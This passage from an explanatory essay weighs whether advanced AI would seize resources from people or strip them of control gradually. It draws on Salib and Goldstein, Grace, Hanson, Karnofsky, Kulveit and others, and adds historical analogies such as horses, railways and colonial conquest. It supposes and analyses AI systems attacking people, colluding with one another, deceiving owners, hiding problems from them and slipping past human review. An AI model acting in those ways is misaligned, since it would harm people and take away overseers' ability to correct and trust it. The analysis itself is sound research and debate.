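Whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. People face the same payoffs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, even though each would get 3,000 if neither attacked, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

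A law that merely protected AI systems from deletion might not solve the problem. Suppose a one-sided attack by people yields 5,000, and they make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI prefers this to a war, which would give it 1,000, and people prefer it to leaving the AI alone, which would give them 3,000. But if the attack yields only 3,999, no such division works, because giving the AI more than 1,000 would leave people with less than 3,000. People would also be tempted to repeal the protection, because everything it gives the AI comes at their expense.

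Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a takeover. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as trading some compute for a new vaccine. If an attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth more than an attack. Both sides gain from these deals, so people would have less reason to repeal the rights later.

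This result depends on how patient the AI is. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting future gains for less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just raise the number of deals needed. But if the two sides make one deal a day and the AI discounts the future by more than about 20 percent a year, all future deals together are worth less than 5,000. The model also treats the 5,000 as a one-time gain, whereas a real winner could keep using the captured resources for as long as the deals would have lasted. Trade would then have to be worth more to the AI than everything it could produce with the whole world's resources.

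Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Both findings are about groups of people who can do roughly the same work, so they are much weaker evidence about a party that could do the other's work for a thousandth of the cost.

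The cost of war gives both sides another reason to make a deal. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40 percent from fighting, and both prefer any deal that gives them more. The same calculation with other odds gives the following results:

| AI's chance of winning | Resources destroyed | AI's share in a deal | People's share in a deal |
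|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40–60% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72–92% | 8–28% |
| 99% | 1% | 98–99% | 1–2% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A deal is possible in every row except the last, but people get less and less from it. In the third row, the proposal prevents a war, and people could be rich with 2 percent of a much larger economy. But the control claim is still true, because AI controls nearly everything.

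Salib and Goldstein accept that the incentives disappear in the last row, where an arbitrarily powerful AI could win while losing almost nothing and would have no need to trade. They argue that an AI system would have to be extremely powerful for this to happen. It would need weapons that were cheap, left the world's resources intact, and worked too fast for people to destroy anything in response. Or it would need so much compute and energy that it saved nothing by leaving a job to people.

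The rights themselves could make seizure more likely to succeed, since an AI system could use its income to buy compute, weapons or political influence. Suppose that rights raise T from 5 to 60, so that seizure is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 71 percent, instead of 32 percent. If the AI system's property also raises that chance from 30 to 80 percent, the rights have given a previously peaceful system a reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein would withdraw the rights from AI systems that used their wealth to become more dangerous, but that would work only if people noticed in time and could still enforce the withdrawal.

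### Whether AI systems would be powerful enough

Grace doubts that greater intelligence would bring so much power. She compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day for a pot of water, with an average person in modern America, who can buy drinks from overseas. She attributes the difference to accumulated, shared knowledge and large-scale cooperation. An AI system somewhat smarter than any person would therefore still be far less capable than humanity. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

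This is a good objection to the idea that a single, slightly superhuman system would suddenly take over. It is much weaker against Karnofsky's argument, which is about hundreds of millions of copies that could divide work as a society does. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. But people also draw on society's resources through jobs, bank accounts and legal rights. AI systems that lacked these would have to get them by deception or through human allies.

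She also argues that intelligence gives only a modest advantage within a society. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and they don't run the world. Elephants are much smarter than gnats but don't rule them. One reply is that AI systems, unlike clever people, could copy themselves and work around the clock. Salib and Goldstein point out that even an AI system less intelligent than people could do both.

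Grace also objects that AI agents would compete with people who have AI tools. An AI agent that made art in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist in 2022 using an image generator. If the tools improve as quickly as the agents, people might never fall far behind. Some tasks may also leave little room for improvement, such as tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can't beat a competent one.

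Grace acknowledges that an agent would have some advantages over a person with a tool. It can consider the final goal at every step, and it doesn't lose time passing work back and forth. She expects this to matter most in short tasks and in strategic situations that change quickly. Conflicts would often be like that, so the objection seems more reassuring about science than about fighting. Karnofsky adds that the AI systems people relied on for help might be working with the other AI systems.

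### Whether their goals would call for it

Grace argues that taking over the universe would be a terrible way to pursue nearly all of her many goals, including romance. It might help a little if it took no effort or resources, but it would be extremely difficult and require a great deal of both. A clever system whose goal was to increase Amazon's market share might likewise find that selling things worked better than killing everyone. She adds that an agent whose goals concern only the near future has little reason to accumulate resources, just as someone who wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time raising money for better chess training.

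In the formula, these are reasons to expect a high T or a low chance of success. The usual reply is that takeover would be much easier for AI systems than it is for Grace. She agrees that it would be easier, but doubts the difference is large enough to turn a laughable plan into the obviously best one. Her answer gets weaker as AI systems improve, since a later generation might succeed with a plan that is hopeless for an earlier one. A high T still helps, but a T of 95 protects people only until the chance of success reaches 96 percent.

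AI systems also might not pursue goals so consistently. The argument from motive fits an agent that always does whatever best achieves its goal. Grace thinks many useful systems could work more like a huge collection of habits. Such a system might tidy a house very well without looking for new ways to do it, such as buying a cleaning company. AI Impacts makes the same point about horses, which have some goals but are probably more valuable than they would be if they pursued one goal relentlessly.

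Buyers would have good reason to prefer less relentless AI systems if relentless ones endangered their owners. But Grace expects buyers to choose more agency than is good for society, because other people would bear some of the harm. In 2022 she described a possible future in which customers mostly want systems that just turn inputs into outputs. That future already looks less likely. Salib and Goldstein report that leading AI companies are working to make their systems better at pursuing goals, which automating valuable work requires. Even if most of these systems were harmless, a few might still be dangerous.

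Grace's broadest objection is that the argument also applies to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from society's, seek money and influence, and can do things no individual can. It would imply that corporations will take control of the future from people and ruin it. Corporations do cause problems, but few people expect them to end humanity.

Corporations, unlike AI systems, are made of people, who can refuse an order, report a crime or quit. A corporation also can't survive without human workers and customers. Grace anticipates this reply and answers that the original argument should then include these differences. She is right that misaligned goals and superhuman abilities aren't enough to cause disaster. But AI that could do nearly every economic task would remove these restraints, including from corporations that replaced their staff with it.

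### Law and competition among AI systems

Hanson expects AI systems to compete with each other within a legal system, much as companies do now. In a 2023 exchange, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his view that organizations are already "super-intelligences" compared with individuals, and that competition keeps them tolerable. He expects some future AI ventures to suffer the equivalent of a coup, but he thinks people as a whole will do fine if each venture is only a small part of the world economy.

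Hanson argues that several unlikely things would have to happen together for one AI system to overpower everyone. It would have to discover something extremely powerful, keep its competitors from using the same discovery, and manage its own enormous growth. Its owners would also have to fail to notice that its goals had changed. He expects the transition to an AI economy to last about a decade, which would give developers plenty of time to find problems through ordinary testing.

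His critic answers that a superintelligent system could build its own economy from scratch and would find coordination easy. A commenter, evidently Hanson, objects that the system would be superintelligent only after its explosive growth, so its superintelligence can't explain why nobody noticed the growth when it began. This is a good objection. Another commenter replies that developers in 2023 had no good way to measure dangerous abilities and nothing that would automatically stop training when a system acquired them. On that view, negligence would be enough to explain why nobody stopped the growth.

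Competition among AI systems might not protect people, even if no single system became dominant. Karnofsky, like Yudkowsky, argues that a balance of power among AI systems doesn't help if they all have goals that differ from people's and are willing to work together. The outcome would then depend on the combined strength of the AI systems compared with that of people. But this assumes AI systems could trust each other, and rivals with different goals might find that as difficult as people do.

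Law could discourage AI systems from robbing people. If AI systems relied on courts to protect their property from each other, they would have a selfish reason to keep the courts working, and robbing people might set a precedent that endangered their own property. This would protect people only if AI systems could not weaken people's property rights without weakening their own. Groups have often protected their own members' property while taking that of outsiders. European settlers in the Americas, for example, respected each other's title to land they had taken from its inhabitants.

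## How people could lose control of resources without any seizure

People could also lose control of resources while courts enforced every contract and every AI system followed its instructions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how firms, governments and individuals might hand work and decisions to AI because each of them gained by doing so, until people had too little influence to reverse the process.

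### Why institutions serve people

Economies and governments give people much of what they want partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the more important reason is that economies and governments can't run without people. A café sells coffee to customers who have money mainly because they work, and other workers grow, ship and brew the coffee. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labor, so most production is done by people and for people.

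Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers who will carry out his orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence gave rulers a reason to fund schools and extend political rights.

AI that could do nearly every job would remove the need. Taxes are the easiest case to work out. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give a formula, taken from Korinek and Lockwood, for the most a government can raise by taxing labor, as a fraction of GDP:

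(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to capital (equipment, buildings and everything else productive besides labor) and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to taxes. If ε is 1, the limit is 37.5 percent of GDP when capital receives 40 percent of income, but only 1 percent when capital receives 99 percent. A government in the second position would have to live off taxes on AI and other capital, much as some governments now live off oil, and its budget would hardly depend on whether its citizens prospered. It might not need their obedience either, if AI could operate its weapons and watch for unrest.

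Organizations that kept people in charge would then lose ground to competitors that didn't. A firm whose staff review every decision is slower than one that lets AI decide. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, and few similar requirements apply to AI. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, so employers have even fewer people to hire instead of AI. Governments face similar pressure from rivals that automate their armies and administrations.

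Finally, a loss of influence in one area can cause losses in others. AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying, as tobacco companies did for decades, and friendlier laws would then raise those profits further. If the state taxes AI to support everyone who has lost a job, people will have enough to live on, but they will lose their leverage as taxpayers and the state will have more power over them. Culture might also protect people less than it once did. Kulveit and colleagues argue that an ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI could keep spreading it without any followers.

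These mechanisms are plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong they are. Governments must also have reasons to care about citizens besides their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and because most workers expect to be old one day. Nobody knows how an elected government would treat its citizens if nearly all of them were in a pensioner's economic position.

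### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose they control 80 out of an output of 100, and later 400 out of 10,000. They control five times as much, but their share has fallen from 80 percent to 4 percent. Economic growth would look excellent even if most of it went into computing facilities that served no human purpose.

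In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is enormous. AI operations might outbid them for land and energy, as could happen in Barnett's model. Producers might also stop serving them. If human spending became a tiny part of the market, a fertilizer plant might earn more by selling its natural gas to a data center, and farms would lose their supplier. Entertainment could stay cheap, because producing it takes mostly computation.

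The control claim is true in both cases, even if people in the first live better than anyone does today. But somebody must own the other 9,600 in the example. If the owners are shareholders who could redirect it whenever they liked, some people still control it, and only the rest have lost their influence.

### Ownership by a few people

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect a future in which people still own everything but most of them own very little. They think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In their view, accumulating capital lowered returns and raised wages, because a hammer is worth less when there aren't enough hands to use it. Robots that needed no workers would stay useful as they multiplied, so returns would no longer fall in this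 way and the share of income going to owners of capital would rise toward 100 percent.

Ownership is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 if everyone has the same to 1 if one person has everything, the United States scores 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and apparently more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The poorer half of Americans hold about 50 percent of their wealth in real estate, and cheap houses aren't useful for making chips or robots. Small investors may also miss the fastest growth, because so much of it happens in private companies, which held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now.

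Small differences in saving would then compound. Suppose two families each own 100 and earn 10 percent a year on it, but the first reinvests all its income and the second spends half.

| Years | First family's wealth | Second family's wealth | First family's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 50 | 11,739 | 1,147 | 91% |
| 100 | 1,378,061 | 13,150 | 99% |

The second family ends up 131 times richer than it started but has less than 1 percent of the total. If the whole economy worked this way, the income claim would be true in an extreme form, but the control claim would not follow, because the first family would still decide what its robots built.

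In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson replies that ownership would hardly matter, since robots that could do every job could also give everyone whatever they wanted. This is true of things robots can make more of, but not of land, and Thompson leaves out the political power that comes with owning nearly everything. Like Imas, he also expects people to keep paying for human work. Trammell has since accepted part of this point, writing in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that some goods, such as concerts, include human performers by definition, and that the premise of full automation is therefore open to question.

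Ben Thompson also finds it odd to suppose that AI could become so capable and still obey human owners under today's property law. He thinks it more realistic that humans would lose control. That is a reason to doubt that a few families would own the future, but it makes it more likely that AI would take control of resources.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that the owners' share of income would get close to 100 percent. On the path that Trammell and Patel describe, capital has to grow without limit, so one more machine must always earn enough to make saving worthwhile. If savers want a return of 3 percent a year, and AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year as better hardware appears, a new machine must earn more than 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist. If returns fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with owners receiving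 70 or 80 percent of income. Albrecht gives good reasons not to assume that a rising share must reach 100 percent. But 80 percent would still be most income, so the objection limits the claim about income more than it refutes it.

### Whether voters could still tax the owners

Trammell and Patel think only a steep, progressive, worldwide tax on capital could keep inequality in check. Albrecht answers that workers would end up paying it. If savers insist on 4 percent after tax and the government takes half, a machine has to earn 8 percent before tax. Firms then buy fewer machines, so workers have less equipment and their wages fall. The drop in wages is a serious problem during the transition, but it fades as AI takes over the work, because there are fewer wages left to lower. The government could also give the revenue to the workers.

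Investors can also avoid a country's tax on capital by investing elsewhere. Suppose they hold equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax, so they put all new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a 5 percent return, the lower-tax country would have twice as much capital as the other in around a decade. At a 100 percent return, which they think is possible after full automation, this would take a year at most. They therefore want countries to coordinate, but they admit this will be hard because one successful tax haven might outgrow the rest of the world combined.

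Irwin and colleagues would avoid the problem by taxing AI where people use it. Wherever the servers were, a government might add 10 percent to the price of tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies bill for. Irwin and colleagues want such taxes in place before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. But their proposal would exempt businesses that use AI to make something else, so the tax wouldn't discourage a firm from replacing its staff with AI. It would also raise a shrinking share of output as human consumption became a smaller part of the economy.

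All these taxes need a government that still answers to voters. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes how a government might stop answering to them, which he calls a tail risk, not a forecast. In his scenario, governments competing with other countries exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up industries such as energy and logistics, then become so important to national security that they merge with the state. They can punish a country by cutting off its AI. Since the elite no longer needs workers or soldiers, it has no reason to keep public education or pay everyone a basic income.

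Carvalho worries less about who controls the AI than about who controls the people in charge of it. In his scenario, a small elite decides how to use most resources. This supports the income claim but, like the story of the two families, does not settle the control claim.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that people have power if the economy needs them or if they can do enough damage, and that AI might give many more people the power to do damage, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. They don't want anyone to have that much destructive power, but they think people could arrange to keep enough to demand a say, just as people whose jobs no longer keep them fit can go to a gym. Kulveit replies that people's share of useful force would fall to zero along with their share of capital, so their threats would stop working. He seems to be right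 if AI is as good at defense as at everything else. If attack stays much easier than defense, ordinary people might keep their leverage, but any extremist could also do great damage.

### When owners stop directing their AI

For AI to take control of resources, even the owners must lose their say over them, which could happen without their giving up any legal right. An investor who asks AI to manage her portfolio still controls her money if she can find out what the AI is doing, tell it to stop, and move the money elsewhere. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise argue that delegation isn't permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

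The faster an AI makes decisions, the harder it is for people to check what it is doing. Suppose it makes a million decisions a day, and a reviewer checks 480 of them, one a minute for eight hours. If 1 percent of the decisions are bad and the reviewer can recognize them, a random sample will almost certainly include some. But if there is one disastrous decision a day, the reviewer will come across one about every six years on average. Human review can therefore detect common faults yet be nearly useless against rare ones. It also works less well if the reviewer can't tell good decisions from bad, and Carvalho expects people to invest less in learning skills once they have to compete with AI.

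AI could become difficult to replace once it runs whole companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies prefer to deal with each other because human-run ones take too long. Eventually these companies form a closed network that needs no human workers or customers. Each company might still have human shareholders. But a company whose board brought back human managers would lose its business partners, and shareholders who disliked the arrangement could only sell their shares to someone else.

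Owners might also give up control on purpose. Trammell and Patel expect more wealth to sit in trusts and foundations that commit to spending slowly, and note that an AI system may be easier to hold to a policy than a human trustee. American foundations generally have to spend 5 percent of their assets a year, which would hardly slow their growth if annual returns were 50 percent. An AI system could then manage a growing fortune forever on a dead person's instructions, with no living person directing it.

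People could lose control of resources even if AI systems own nothing. American law bars AI systems from owning property, as explained earlier, but it lets them manage what a person or company owns, so it does little to stop them from making the owner's decisions.

If lawmakers let AI systems keep property for themselves, people's share of wealth might shrink even without theft or fraud. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that AI systems would end up with all the capital, because the best investors would be AI systems told to maximize returns. Suppose AI systems start with 1 percent of all capital and reinvest everything they earn, while people spend half their income. At a return of 10 percent, the AI systems own more than half of all capital after 99 years, and at 50 percent after about 26. People could prevent this by saving as large a share of their income as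 the AI systems did, but then they would never spend much of their wealth.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting what AI may own and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such rules to delay the loss of control at best, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them.

### What could keep people in charge

Owners can dismiss an AI manager that serves them badly, and competition doesn't stop them from keeping a human one. Suppose an AI manager earns 10 percent a year and a human-supervised one earns 7 percent. After 50 years, a cautious owner who chose human supervision has 29 times as much as at the start, about a quarter of what an owner who delegated everything has. A firm that sells in a competitive market has less freedom, since slightly higher costs can bankrupt it. Competition could therefore remove people from management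 much faster than from ownership. Cautious owners would keep control of their wealth, which would grow more slowly than the economy.

The right to dismiss an AI manager might be of little use if the AI is misaligned, because an owner who learns about its work mainly from its own reports can't act on problems it hides. An owner could also lose control to an aligned AI by not paying attention, but could then take it back.

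Preventing destitution would take little redistribution. If output grew 100-fold and the population stayed the same, 1 percent of output would give everyone today's average income, though that income would buy less if land and energy had become expensive. Mowshowitz agrees that a very small tax would be enough, but adds that once people have no leverage, the payment is charity. Collecting even a small tax requires AI that obeys the government, and distributing the money requires a government willing to do so. The payments would address the worry about absolute disempowerment but not relative disempowerment, because they wouldn't restore anyone's influence.

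Aligned AI might help people notice that they were losing control of resources and do something about it. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests in processes too fast for people to follow. This remedy relies on alignment more than the others do, since a misaligned delegate would be worse than no delegate.

Honest AI advice might not be enough, because people can understand a problem and still make it worse. Suppose each of ten firms gains 5 by replacing its managers with AI, but each replacement costs all ten firms 1 each through lost customers and weaker public institutions. Whatever the others do, a firm is 4 better off if it automates. If all ten automate, each ends up 5 worse off than if none had. Even if an honest AI adviser explained this to every firm, they would still automate unless they could make a binding agreement. Trammell and Patel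 have a faint hope that AI will make such agreements easier by catching cheats quickly and making threats of punishment credible. Kulveit and colleagues call for research into the problem and write that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

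## Historical cases: horses, railways, conquest and resource-rich states

No economy has had machines that could do all its work, so people on both sides of the debate also argue from history. Those who expect AI to displace people point to working horses and colonial conquest, while those who doubt it point to railway companies and other owners of new technologies, who kept little of the value they created. States funded by oil are a test of what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' work.

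### Working horses

The Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief made the best-known comparison between workers and horses. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people would become less important in production, just as horses had in farming, where tractors eventually replaced them all.

The number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below 2 million by 1924, according to a passage by the economic historian Gregory Clark quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. Clark writes "England", but he probably means Britain, since the National Army Museum's *Horse power in the First World War* puts the number of horses of all kinds in Britain in 1901 at just over 3 million. He argues that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay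 for the horse's feed.

The peak came more than a century after the first factories. Britain had about a million horses in 1811, and the number tripled while steam engines spread. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains why. Trains nearly wiped out the coaches between Liverpool and Manchester, which fell from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Steam replaced horses at one task but made them more valuable at others. The internal combustion engine eventually replaced them at nearly all their tasks, so the century of experience before 1900 was a poor guide to how machines would soon affect horses.

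Olmstead and Rhode (2001) report in *Reshaping the Landscape* that the number of horses and mules on US farms fell from 26.7 million in 1918 to fewer than 3 million in 1960.

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 88% |
| 1960 | 72% (in 1959) | 97% |

In 1940 more than half of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, yet tractors already supplied most of the power. Large farms had switched first, so counting farms understated how far tractors had replaced horses. Early tractors were good for plowing, but they couldn't weed between rows of growing crops until a suitable model came out in 1924.

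Tractors made feed cheaper, and the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. Farmers still replaced their horses, probably because horses also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time. Olmstead and Rhode cite official estimates that by 1944 tractors saved American farmers 940 million hours a year in the fields and another 760 million looking after animals. Horses also needed land, about three acres of crops each. In 1915 American horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres. By 1960 they needed only 5 million, and farmers used the rest mostly to feed people and cattle.

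Horses had a comparative advantage even while machines were replacing them. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an example in which a horse can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, and a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. If the horse plows an acre so the tractor doesn't have to, the tractor can haul 10 more ton-miles. But if the extra hauling earns the farmer less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

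Leontief noticed that ordinary statistics would have hidden the problem. If a farm that once needed ten horses brings in the same harvest with one, output per horse has risen tenfold, even though the last horse is no stronger and may be replaced next. Rising output per worker is therefore poor evidence that employers will keep needing workers.

Leontief (1979) also recognized a limit to the comparison, writing in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that humans, unlike horses, can reason and vote. He hoped they would vote for shorter working hours and policies to support their incomes. The mass unemployment he feared hasn't happened so far. American unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982 but has generally been far lower since. This is probably because the machines of the past 40 years have been more like the railway than the tractor, replacing people at some tasks while creating others.

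Horses also owned nothing. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that trade theory is about parties who can refuse to trade, which a horse couldn't do. Its owner kept what it produced and decided whether to feed it or breed from it. A person who loses a job can retrain, live on savings or vote for a pension.

These differences are real, but most don't make a person's work more valuable. Savings and votes give people income that doesn't come from work, but only as long as others respect them. Retraining helps only if people can still do some other work more cheaply than machines. The history of horses is therefore good evidence that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living, but it can't show whether AI will replace people as completely as the engine replaced horses.

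Horse numbers did partly recover. The United States had about 5.3 million horses in 1999, almost all kept for recreation. This resembles the future in which people work mainly where customers want a human, except that the recovery depended entirely on what the horses' owners enjoyed.

### Owners of earlier technologies

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and customers got nearly all the rest. If AI is similar, its developers won't end up with most of the world's income. But the figure is an average over a huge number of innovations, many easy to copy, so it is weak evidence about a single company with a long lead. Even a 2 percent share would give developers $2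 trillion a year if AI added $100 trillion a year to world output.

Catalini cites estimates from Hornbeck and Rotemberg's *Growth Off the Rails* (2024) that American railways in 1890 earned their owners an annual return of 3.5 percent, while the return to society as a whole was 48 percent. The railways had cost about $8.1 billion, including land, and earned $285 million a year. To get the social return, Hornbeck and Rotemberg add $414 million a year for the increase in the value of farmland and $3.2 billion for higher productivity in the rest of the economy. The owners therefore kept about 7 percent of the total.

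Nearly all of the social return comes from the $3.2 billion. Hornbeck and Rotemberg argue that American businesses were producing too little, for reasons such as high markups and difficulty borrowing, so an extra dollar spent on materials or labor produced more than a dollar of value. These businesses expanded when railways let them reach more customers. Without railways, national productivity would have been 26.7 percent lower.

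But this assumes that workers would have gone elsewhere until those who remained were as well off as they had been with railways. In the model, this makes the American population 66 percent smaller. If the population had stayed the same, productivity would have been only 5.5 percent lower. Earlier studies assumed that businesses were already producing the right amount, and put the whole gain from railways at around 3 percent of national income.

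| Assumption about the United States without railways | Social return | Railways' share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Population 66% smaller | 48% | 7% |
| Population 33% smaller | 29% | 12% |
| Same population | 17% | 21% |
| Gain only in land values | 9% | 41% |

Only the top row is Hornbeck and Rotemberg's own result. The other rows are rough because they use the same formula with the pair's alternative estimates but leave the farmland figure unchanged. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the truth about population lies between the extremes. Other people got more than half of the gain in every row, so the basic lesson holds, but the 48 percent figure is close to the top of the range.

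These other people weren't necessarily workers. In the top row, workers are by assumption no better off with railways than without them, because newcomers keep arriving until any gain in living standards is gone. The benefits go to landowners and businesses. If the population is fixed, workers' welfare would have been about a third lower without railways. AI could affect wages much as the newcomers do in the top row, since companies could add AI workers much faster than immigrants could cross an ocean.

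It is also unclear why the railways kept so little. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that railways would still have provided about two-thirds of their productivity benefit at double the price, so many customers would presumably have paid more. Competition is one explanation. Companies built too many lines and fought price wars, and more than 100 went into receivership after the Panic of 1893. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, find a similar pattern in electricity, telecoms and aviation, where the companies that built the capacity earned thin margins or went bankrupt. They report that telecom capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years around the late 1990s, and that the resulting crash erased about $2 trillion of market value.

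But their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks regulation was the main reason in railways, electricity and telecoms. If he is right, the history is mostly evidence about the effects of regulation, and AI companies might keep much more if governments didn't regulate them. Narayanan and Kapur also name two exceptions: cloud companies, which made it expensive for customers to leave, and the chip manufacturer TSMC, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips.

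When a technology's owners fail to keep the value it creates, that value can also go to another giant company. Catalini gives the example of the Pennsylvania Railroad, then the world's largest freight carrier. When its affiliate moved into oil refining, Standard Oil, which supplied most of the railway's oil traffic, switched its freight to rival lines. After a ruinous price war and a strike in 1877, Standard Oil took over the affiliate's assets.

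Electricity transformed manufacturing more completely. Catalini reports that electric motors' share of the power driving American factories rose from under 5 percent in 1899 to almost 80 percent three decades later, while annual labor productivity growth rose from 1.5 to 5.1 percent. He thinks factories got most of the benefit because power companies became regulated utilities that charged by the kilowatt-hour. This is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much of the benefit went to the power companies, and other changes in the factories may also have contributed to the faster growth.

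All these comparisons share a weakness with Gans's and Catalini's examples: the technologies couldn't replace the people who used them. A railway company couldn't grow the wheat it carried, so it needed farmers in a way that the owner of AGI might not.

Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to try to escape the pattern by selling finished work or "digital workers" instead of access to a model. They note that these companies would then compete for what employers spend on labor, which is far more than employers spend on software. A digital worker that had learned a firm's unwritten knowledge might also be nearly impossible to dismiss. They still think no single company is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate the market.

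### Conquest

The history of conquest is relevant to whether a stronger party would respect other people's property. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Europeans could get richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but in some cases could get even richer by taking their land.

Europeans in North America both traded with Indigenous peoples and took their land. The Hudson's Bay Company, founded in 1670, bought furs from Indigenous hunters for two centuries. It had few soldiers and depended on the hunters' skill. When Canada wanted the territory for farmers, the company gave up its claim for £300,000, and nobody consulted the people who lived there. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White describes a similar period around the Great Lakes, when Europeans and Native nations needed each other as trading partners and allies, and neither could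 dominate. That period ended once American settlers no longer needed the Native nations for trade or alliance.

The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argue in *Raid or Trade?* (1994) that whether settlers negotiated for land or took it by force depended largely on how much of the burden of fighting they bore. Settlers mostly negotiated when they would have had to fight for the land themselves, and used force more often once a standing army did the fighting at taxpayers' expense.

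Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall attributes the conquest mainly to disease and divisions among the Indigenous peoples, and partly to steel weapons. Smallpox killed a large part of the capital's population, including an emperor, and tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside the Spanish. In tropical Africa, by contrast, disease killed Europeans, and until the nineteenth century they mostly stayed on the coast and traded.

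The East India Company was mainly a trading business for about 150 years. When it attacked the Mughal Empire in the 1680s, it lost and had to pay a fine. By the 1750s the empire had broken up into rival states. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 company troops, most of them Indian, defeated a Bengali army more than ten times as large. The Bengali commander Mir Jafar had secretly agreed to hold back, and Indian bankers supported the plot. In 1765 the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it used the revenue to buy the textiles it had previously paid for with imported silver. William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019) emphasizes how much the company relied on Indian soldiers and credit.

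These cases suggest that a long history of peaceful trade is weak evidence that a party will stay peaceful once it can win a conflict. The East India Company was about as greedy in 1700 as in 1765, but by 1765 it had a better chance of success. The cases also make it more plausible that AI systems could find human allies, as Karnofsky expects.

Some of the differences make AI look less dangerous than the conquerors. European companies and armies had governments behind them, while AI systems run on hardware that people own and can switch off. The conquerors also wanted land and money, and we can't tell from history whether AI systems will want anything similar. But AI looks more dangerous in one way, because AI that could do all the work wouldn't need people. Conquerors needed local people as soldiers, miners and taxpayers, which gave those people some bargaining power even after a defeat.

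### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on citizens' taxes and labor. Oil-rich states are the closest thing to a test of this, because a few thousand workers can produce most of a government's revenue.

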